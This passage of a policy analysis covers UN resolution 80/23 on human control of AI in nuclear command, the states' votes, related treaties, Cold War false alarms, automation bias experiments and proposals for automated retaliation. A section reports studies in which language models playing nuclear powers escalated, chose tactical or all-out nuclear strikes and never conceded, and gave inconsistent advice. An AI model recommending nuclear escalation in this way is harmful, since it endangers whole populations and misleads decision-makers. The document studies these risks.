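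In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of the weapons' command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand therefore also applies to systems without AI, such as older rule-based software or the equipment of Russia's Perimeter. It covers the systems, whereas Biden and Xi's Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president who ordered a strike on the advice of an unsupervised program would satisfy the Lima statement but not paragraph 1. But the paragraph does not require a person at every step. A government could argue that it controls a system by setting its rules in advance and oversees it by having an officer watch a screen.

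In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to publish national policies, which outsiders could check. The policies should give assurances that nuclear command systems using AI will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also put these assurances into practice, and governments should voluntarily tell other states how they are doing so, as far as national security allows.

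The second assurance probably means that no system may decide on nuclear use by itself. A literal reading would be odd, because a warning program that raises an alarm in a sense initiates a decision.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also uses "nuclear-weapon States" for the five countries it recognises. If paragraph 2 uses the term in that sense, it leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Paragraph 1 isn't addressed to particular countries, so it covers all nine that have nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani use the term for all nine. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could claim that their 2022 joint paper already makes the promises in paragraph 2, but it describes no procedures, and the Assembly wants the policies to be put into operation as well as published.

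Paragraph 3 stresses the "urgent need" for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of missile tests, that reassure states about each other's intentions. It leaves this work to existing disarmament bodies, treaty conferences and regional forums, and sets no deadline. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

The Assembly did not define AI, human control or oversight. The missing definition of AI matters little in paragraph 1, which covers every system, but it matters more in paragraph 2. A government that counts only machine learning as AI would have much less to report under that paragraph than one that also counts rule-based programs. Mennesson and Harjani add that nobody has settled how to hold a government accountable for systems it keeps secret.

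### Does the resolution cover early warning?

The words "early warning" do not appear in the resolution, so whether the demand covers warning satellites, radars and the software that interprets their data depends on what "command, control and communications systems" means.

The United States treats its warning sensors as part of its nuclear command system, and Mennesson and Harjani also include "situational awareness" among the functions of such systems. The preamble supports this reading because it refers to distorted "decision-making environments" and "shortened action and response windows", and a faulty warning is one of the most obvious ways AI could cause either.

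A government could still defend a narrower reading. In China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software. Diplomats sometimes list early warning separately, as the parties to the Prohibition Treaty did in 2026, which suggests they do not consider it clearly included. The preamble also describes the decision to launch as one of the most sensitive stages. The wider reading fits the resolution's purpose better, because human control over a decision means little if nobody controls the information used to make it. But a government that left its warning satellites out of a published policy would not clearly be defying the Assembly.

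### Legal effect

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly only recommend measures to governments on matters like this, even when it uses the word "demands". The Security Council can impose duties, but each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can veto its decisions.

An Assembly resolution can still serve as evidence that states believe a rule of customary law exists. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice examined earlier resolutions in which the Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. It found that they did not establish such a rule, because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, and none of the states that operate nuclear command systems supported it. Repeating the vote every year would not change this unless some of those states began voting in favor.

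### Who voted against, and why

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea) and three states without nuclear weapons (Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic). The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

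The First Committee had already approved Mexico's draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the text A/80/56 and dates this vote to 6 November. The "56" comes from the number of the committee's draft, L.56. The date is too late, because delegations were already explaining their votes on 3 November.

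Russia gave the fullest reasons, on 30 October 2025. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), shows that it made three objections:

- Nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from strategic stability, the wider balance between nuclear powers, and the discussion belongs primarily among states with nuclear weapons because it is so sensitive.
- The draft was premature and prejudged the results of wider talks on military AI.
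- States have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

Russia is right that the resolution leaves those terms undefined. But paragraph 3 calls for the common understandings that Russia says are missing, and the only other way Russia proposed to reach them was through talks among nuclear-armed states. There were no such talks on AI when Russia spoke. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Russia, China and the United States promised at Shenzhen a year later still has no timetable.

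Mennesson and Harjani report that France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China gave a similar reason for abstaining. The American delegate referred the committee to a joint explanation of vote that France had delivered for the three allies (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The allies' description of the text is accurate. The preamble mentions opportunities, but mainly in verifying disarmament and making it more transparent and harder to reverse. It does not mention that AI might reduce false alarms or keep communications working under attack.

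This omission is a weak reason for voting against the resolution, because paragraph 1 allows for AI in command systems and calls only for people to control them. Japan and Australia, both American allies, had the same complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia also wanted more on the opportunities, but voted in favour because the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control of nuclear decisions.

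Outside analysts therefore suspect a further motive. The Observer Research Foundation believes that the major nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy. Mennesson and Harjani think they wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct. That would explain why France and the United Kingdom rejected a text whose preamble quotes their own promise, because a government can more easily interpret or change a promise it made by itself than one the Assembly has demanded. None of the governments gave this reason, so it remains a guess.

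India explained its abstention on 3 November 2025, saying that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". It made a similar statement in October 2026. In its 2025 explanation, India also said that AI could improve nuclear command, that the subject needed more deliberation because states interpret key concepts differently, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because its political leaders keep close control of the weapons. But it urges India to modernise its command system so that the country could still retaliate after an attack. The abstention leaves India free to do this and is consistent with its statements about human decisions.

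Pakistan's main complaint was that the resolution is too narrow because it covers only command systems. It leaves out, for example, an AI that helps conventional forces find missile submarines, which could threaten a state's ability to retaliate without being part of any nuclear command system. The gap is real, but covering such systems would have brought conventional forces into the resolution and probably lost it votes. Pakistan's other complaint, about differences in how states run and disclose their systems, applies mainly to paragraph 2, because published policies would reveal those differences.

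On 30 October, North Korea and Israel explained their votes on other nuclear texts but did not mention this one. North Korea defended its nuclear status, which it called irreversible.

### The supporters' complaints and Mexico's reply

Some supporters thought the text was too weak. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in trying to win over nuclear-weapon states that still "elected to turn their back". Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the phrase "possible risks" in the title because they consider the risks real. Iran wanted future versions to reflect more of its proposals.

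Switzerland voted in favour but made the most technical criticisms. It said the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons or set out concretely how the follow-up should proceed. It abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical weaknesses, arguing that the paragraph conflated the dangers of AI with malfunction and intrusion, which are problems of any digital system. It also said the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. That last objection is fair if the paragraph describes present systems, in which officers and a president stand between a program's output and a launch, but less so if it is a warning about future ones.

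The committee does not let a sponsor explain its vote on its own draft, so Mexico had to answer its critics when it introduced the text. It told delegates "this is your text", saying that consultations had begun in July and that the draft reflected their proposals. It added that the resolution would cost nothing and create no mechanism or new process. Mexico answered the charge that the resolution was too early by saying that governments had raised the danger in many forums and that failing to address it could lead to a catastrophe.

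Mexico did not directly answer Russia's claim that the discussion belongs primarily among nuclear-armed states. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, which urged governments to support the draft, argued that all states have a role in developing common understandings. The argument for including states without nuclear weapons is that a nuclear war would harm them too. The argument for Russia's view is that only nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, and they are unlikely to describe those systems in front of 193 governments. Paragraph 3 leaves room for smaller talks alongside the Assembly's debates.

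### The 2026 session

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that the First Committee or the General Assembly had adopted a new resolution or decision that year under the item on AI in nuclear command. Paragraph 4 put the item on the provisional agenda but did not require anyone to propose a text.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because the committee handles about sixty texts a year and the press covers few of them. Jiji Press, a Japanese agency, did report the committee's 27 October vote on a disarmament resolution led by Japan, with 150 in favour, seven against and 25 abstentions. India's statement of 19 October shows that delegations still discussed nuclear command, whether or not they voted on it.

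Paragraph 3 offers other forums for the work, but they are not promising. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which is supposed to negotiate disarmament treaties, works by consensus and has not agreed on a treaty since the 1990s. Mexico itself regretted in October 2025 that the Conference could not fulfil its mandate. The treaty conferences have either produced no text or agreed on one without the nuclear-armed states.

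### The resolutions on military AI in general

The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on AI in the military domain. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first, which became resolution 79/239 in December 2024. The draft encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, it also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and existing proposals for rules, with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That limit kept the Secretary-General's report from duplicating the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

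AI in nuclear command falls within this remit because it is a military use of AI but not an autonomous weapon. However, the UN's summaries of the draft and of the next resolution don't mention nuclear weapons. Governments can choose to discuss them or to talk about other subjects, such as logistics or training.

The next resolution, 80/58, passed on the same day as the nuclear text. It arranged for governments to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions, proposed norms and possible next steps in informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the exchanges the first such gathering under UN auspices and notes that non-governmental organisations also attended. The UN's disarmament office was to prepare a summary for the Assembly's autumn session. Informal exchanges cannot adopt rules, so even a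 detailed discussion of nuclear command there would not have bound governments.

The table compares how the nuclear-armed states voted. "Not opposed" covers states that voted in favour or did not take part, but not those that abstained.

| State | 79/239, military AI (2024, committee vote) | 80/58, military AI (2025) | 80/23, nuclear command (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In favour | Against | Against |
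| Russia, North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Not opposed | Against | Against |
| France, United Kingdom | Not opposed | Not opposed | Against |
| China, India, Pakistan | Not opposed | Not opposed | Abstained |

France and the United Kingdom were willing to discuss military AI at the UN but voted against a resolution about their nuclear command systems. China, India and Pakistan made the same distinction more mildly. The United States changed its position on the whole subject of military AI between 2024 and 2025. Klare reports that it said Resolution 80/58 risked starting down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. He connects this objection with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The resolution arranged only a three-day discussion, so the delegation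 must have been worried about what might follow.

Russia voted against the general resolutions as well as the nuclear one. These votes are consistent, because Russia wanted the wider context of strategic stability among nuclear powers, which the general resolutions do not provide either. But Russia therefore supports none of the Assembly's current tracks on military AI.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

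The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is about who may have nuclear weapons. Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from transferring the weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". Article II forbids the other parties from receiving the weapons or control over them.

A program that a state runs itself is not a recipient, so the word "control" does not rule out giving control to it. The argument for a prohibition would be stronger if a private contractor could operate or alter software able to launch the weapons, because a company can be a recipient. The government would answer that the company acted on its orders and controlled nothing. There is no public evidence of such an arrangement.

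Article VI is a better basis for an AI rule. It requires every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm. A limit on automation could be such a measure if rivals are racing to automate. The treaty's preamble also refers to the need to make every effort to avert nuclear war. But Article VI lets negotiators choose the measures, so a state doesn't breach it just by adding AI to its command system. Many non-nuclear states would also refuse to accept an AI rule as a substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe and Iran both made this point when they explained their votes for resolution 80/23, and the Assembly included the same reservation about risk-reduction measures in the resolution's preamble.

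The parties review the treaty at conferences, normally every five years, and adopt the final document by consensus. At the 2022 conference, where the three Western powers presented their paper on human control, Russia blocked the final document over passages on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus, so any passages on AI in its drafts were never agreed. Japan's resolution of October 2026 recorded the failure and called on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" on disarmament negotiations, Jiji Press reported.

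Even an agreed document would have applied to only five of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In October 2025 Pakistan told the First Committee that the treaty is "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and that the conclusions of its review conferences do not bind Pakistan. India said there was no question of its joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state, the only status the treaty offers it.

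### The Prohibition Treaty and its 2026 declaration

States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else do so (Scoop, *‘Dangerous Nuclear Rhetoric And Threats’ Trigger Stark Wake-Up Call*, 2025). Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons out of operational status immediately and then destroy them. The drafters therefore had no reason to regulate who or what gives a launch order.

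The ban on assistance could nevertheless affect AI in other countries' nuclear forces. Article 5 requires each party to prevent prohibited activity by people under its jurisdiction. Austria is a party, so if a software company there tried to sell a nuclear-armed state a program to authenticate launch orders, Austria would have good grounds to stop the sale. A program that classifies missile warnings would be a harder case, because warning systems also serve defence and the treaty does not ban them. No public report describes a party using the treaty this way.

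The parties held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Almost 150 countries took part, counting signatories and observers, though the treaty has only 75 parties.

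In their declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. This partly settles the ambiguity in resolution 80/23, because the declaration names early warning among the systems where AI could add risk. But the report does not show that the parties called for human control of early warning specifically. It describes the list of systems as part of the statement about risk, and the call for human control as more general.

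In the declaration, the parties also attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urged every other state to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. A nuclear-armed state whose security policy rests on deterrence would have trouble endorsing the declaration, even if it agreed with all of its text on AI. France told the First Committee in 2025 that the ban treaty is incompatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan and Israel denied that the ban treaty contributes to customary law.

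Mexico had tried a more conciliatory approach in resolution 80/23, which quoted the nuclear powers' own pledges and included a paragraph on opportunities. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it either, though three abstained.

### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico City in 1967, made Latin America and the Caribbean the first inhabited region to ban nuclear weapons. Every country there has joined. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, sees the region's work on AI in nuclear command as a continuation of that diplomacy, and Mexico's leadership of resolution 80/23 supports this view. But he describes the region as trying to keep AI out of nuclear command entirely, while Mexico's text allows for AI under human control. Argentina also voted against the resolution, so the region was not united.

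Similar treaties cover the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. They keep nuclear weapons out of a region, but none limits automation. Nuclear-weapon states can promise through additional protocols not to use nuclear weapons against the members. All five have made that promise for Latin America, though some attached conditions. The promise binds the state, so a nuclear missile that an automated system launched at Mexico by mistake would probably breach it just as a deliberate attack would. In 2025, the United States told the First Committee that it prefers to make such binding promises zone by zone because it can weigh each region's circumstances, and it rejected a single global treaty.

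The zones also permit some equipment that serves nuclear command. Australia belongs to the South Pacific zone, whose treaty bans hosting nuclear explosive devices but not the systems that support them. The joint American-Australian base at Pine Gap relays data from American missile-warning satellites. Because Australia hosts this base and voted for resolution 80/23, it has a direct interest in whether the Assembly's demand for human control extends to early warning.

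## Is a human decision to launch enough of a safeguard?

Nearly every pledge on AI and nuclear weapons requires a person to make the decision to launch. The false alarms of the Cold War support this requirement, because people dismissed every publicly known one. But those people could check the alarms against other evidence, and most were officers who stopped them well before a president had to decide anything. If a leader sees only what one system reports, requiring a human decision adds little protection.

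### What people did during the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without him on board. Officers then checked with the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a launch. GAO, Congress's auditing office, later found that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake.

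A simulation caused a smaller incident the following spring. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), staff at a new radar not yet in service ran a simulation tape on 5 March, and the system treated one simulated target as real. About a minute later, NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, convened a conference to assess the report.

Three more false warnings came within ten days. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown traced them all to a multiplexer, a component of NORAD's computers that combines several streams of data, in *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and officers recognised it at once as an anomaly. A faulty chip caused the second, on 3 June, which lasted about half an hour. According to *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980* on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents,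 screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, which made operators suspicious. Different command centres also showed different numbers, which a real attack would not explain.

After 3 June, engineers changed the program so that it would recognise the error if it happened again. When it did, on 6 June, the new code did not identify it immediately, but the officers had seen the same pattern three days earlier. They had called a threat assessment conference on 3 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that they dealt with the second warning without one, although some bomber crews had already started their engines. False reports were still occurring five years later, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

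The Soviet case of 26 September 1983 was harder. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the centre that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites, which reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Ground radars could not yet confirm or refute the report, because real missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he had not been sure, but that he did not trust the system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

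In 1979 and 1980, the evidence that corrected the machines' errors came largely from other machines. Officers thought to ask for it, but a program could make the same comparison, and American warning rules now require a second kind of sensor to confirm a report. Petrov's judgment is harder to automate because he asked whether a report of five missiles made sense as an act of war. A designer could write a rule that treats so few missiles as suspicious, but only after anticipating that case. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed, because a small first salvo might be an attempt to kill the leadership or a launch by a rogue commander.

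Five dismissed alarms (the one in 1979, the three in 1980 and Petrov's) are weak evidence that people are reliable. Even if each was an independent test, five successes out of five would be statistically compatible with people failing almost half the time. Officers dismissed these alarms, and as far as is known, none reached a head of state who then had to decide whether to launch. A pledge that covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" therefore doesn't protect human judgment at the earlier step, where the officers dismissed the alarms.

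### How often is an alarm real?

Most of a warning system's alarms can be false even if it detects almost every attack. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 0.01%, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days.

Over a million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Of 1,099 alarms, 99 would be real, or about 9%. The share is low because attacks are so much rarer than errors. An operator who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily think an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

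| System | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors whose errors always coincide | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

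Adding a second sensor reduces false alarms far more than making the first one ten times better, provided that their errors are independent. Both would then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. But requiring both to agree means that the pair misses 2% of attacks instead of 1%, and that the alarm has to wait for the slower sensor.

The last two rows show the main reason to be careful with AI in warning systems. A satellite and a radar fail for different reasons. For example, sunlight reflecting off clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite but does not affect a radar. But if one trained model processes data from both, a flaw in that model could produce the same wrong answer from each. Officials could still truthfully say the country had two sensors, but it would have lost most of the protection of having both.

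How far a leader can trust an alarm depends as much on the chance of an attack as on the equipment. A daily chance of 0.01% amounts to about 3.6% a year, which is high for peacetime. If the daily chance were ten times lower, only about 1% of the single sensor's alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, with a daily chance of 1%, about 91% would be real. A leader would therefore be right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but this would also make a false alarm harder to dismiss.

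The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The American system gave four false warnings in the 211 days from 9 November 1979 to 6 June 1980, or about 2% a day, which is twenty times the invented rate. But that period was unusually bad, and one of the warnings lasted only six seconds, so it could hardly have started a war.

The same arithmetic shows how much an officer in the chain helps. If an officer passes on every real alarm from the single sensor but independently rejects 90% of the false ones, the chance that an alarm reaching the President is real rises from 9% to about 50%, the same gain as cutting the sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold. If the officer rejects only 10% of the false alarms, the chance rises to just 10%.

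### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

People sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), established practice had been to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

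Horowitz and Kahn's experiment measured how readily people defer to a machine. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

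People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Deference seems to rise with a little familiarity and fall with a lot. But these figures include cases where switching was the right thing to do. Three-quarters of the participants scored in the lower third of the scale for AI background, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable is based on relatively few people.

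Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, a cadet had an estimated chance of about 8% of following it, and a member of the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task.

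The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they did not test this, and the cadets were volunteers from a single course.

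Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues classify as algorithm aversion, or unwarranted distrust of a machine. The 45% figure probably overstates this aversion. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right.

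These results are mildly reassuring about trained people who can check the answer for themselves. An officer assessing a missile alert cannot look at the missile and often can only compare one program's output with another's. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the error operators would be prone to if a classifier wrongly discarded a signal.

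The risk of automation bias also grows as the technology improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new. An officer whose AI system had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it and less practice at doing so.

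### What language models recommend in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied what advice a president might get from large language models by putting the models into simulated conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested models that ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

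In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player affected knew it was an accident.

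At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. None of the models chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when they were losing.

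Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If time pressure was the cause, a model that seems cautious in ordinary testing may not be cautious in a real nuclear crisis, which would have a deadline of minutes.

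The 95% figure is weak evidence of how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and the games had winners and losers, which rewards boldness. The models also played leaders instead of advising them, and no human players faced the same situations for comparison.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), got a very different result. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action from a fixed list. They varied the wording and the country being advised, and gave each model every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them much more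 often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Jensen and colleagues' results probably differ from Payne's because a single multiple-choice question has no opponent, no history and no chance of victory. An adviser's task looks more like answering those questions, but a real crisis develops over many exchanges, as Payne's games do. Neither study gives a rate that should be applied to a government.

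The models' inconsistency matters more for nuclear command. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee restraint.

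The recommendations also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

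Jensen and colleagues' study has important gaps. They have no expert answers for comparison, and when they let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers. Neither they nor Payne tested the newer models that developers have since released. Jensen and colleagues also leave the effect of AI advice on human decisions to future research. So there is evidence on how people treat an AI that identifies aircraft, and on what AI recommends in a nuclear crisis, but hardly any on what leaders would do with those recommendations.

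### The case for more automation

The strongest argument for more automation is that it could make warnings more reliable. The Observer Research Foundation argues that AI could process information more accurately, reduce human bias and cut false alarms, which might prevent an accidental launch. The calculation supports this in principle, since a tenfold cut in false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 50%. The faults of 1979 and 1980 were also simple enough that a program comparing the displays with the raw sensor data could have flagged them within seconds.

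It is hard to prove that a new system is better. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on no more than 0.01% of days, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. They can speed this up by replaying old recordings and running simulations, but those tests cover only situations that someone has recorded or imagined. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system with little real data to learn from may do well in simulations but badly in operation. An adversary who tampered with the training data could also teach it to ignore a particular threat, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis.

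Advocates also hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time, though nobody has shown that it does. Software that assessed an attack two minutes faster would give the President two more minutes to decide only if commanders did not use that time to launch sooner.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a President might lose the ability to respond before detecting an attack, deciding what to do and giving orders. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the President if it knew that doing so would not prevent retaliation.

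Some evidence supports the deterrence part of this argument. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. But if a threat is credible because nobody can stop it, it is also dangerous when the alarm is false.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's centre for AI, rejected the idea within weeks. He said he strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. Other critics replied that the United States does not have to retaliate within minutes, because its submarines at sea would survive a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin's best answer is that submarines still need an order, and a surprise attack might kill everyone entitled to give one. But clear rules of succession and airborne command posts can address that danger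 while leaving people in charge. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with the same problem, and according to the most detailed account of the system, duty officers in a bunker made the final decision.

The most serious objection to automatic launch is the false-alarm rate, because without a person to stop it, a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. With the hypothetical single sensor, ten out of eleven automatic launches would be mistakes. With two fully independent sensors, a false alarm would occur about once in 2,700 years, but if the sensors shared just 1% of their false alarms, one would occur about every 270 years.

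Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a President who chose the responses in advance would still have made the decision, but that President would have had to decide without knowing the circumstances. Someone writing the rules in 1982 might have told the system to respond to any confirmed launch, and probably would not have foreseen that sunlight on clouds could be mistaken for a missile launch.

### "Human in the loop" and the risk of the whole chain

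If people should stay involved in launch decisions, there is still the question of what "human in the loop" requires them to do. The Observer Research Foundation calls the limits that nuclear-armed states have based on this phrase "loosely defined".

Two officers can both be in the loop but differ in their ability to catch a false alarm. An officer who has several minutes to check the raw radar data, telephone the satellite station and cancel the alert could have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980. Another officer, given thirty seconds and a screen showing "attack, 98%" with a button to confirm, would probably have approved them.

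In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan propose borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation. Nuclear power regulators estimate how likely a chain of failures is to end in a serious accident and compare the result with a numerical limit. In the United States, a common benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core is once in 10,000 years of operation. For nuclear weapons, the limit would apply to the risk of a mistaken launch across the whole system of sensors, software, officers and leader, whatever technology each part uses.

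Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two sensors share 1% of their false alarms, that officers wrongly pass on one false alarm in ten, and that a President orders a launch after one in ten of those. A mistaken launch would then occur about once in 27,000 years. Now suppose that new AI software gives such persuasive explanations for its alarms that officers pass on half of the false ones. A mistaken launch would then occur about once in 5,500 years. The sensors are no worse, and people are still in the loop at every step. The added risk would therefore count against a limit on the risk of the whole chain, but it would not break a promise to keep a human in the loop.

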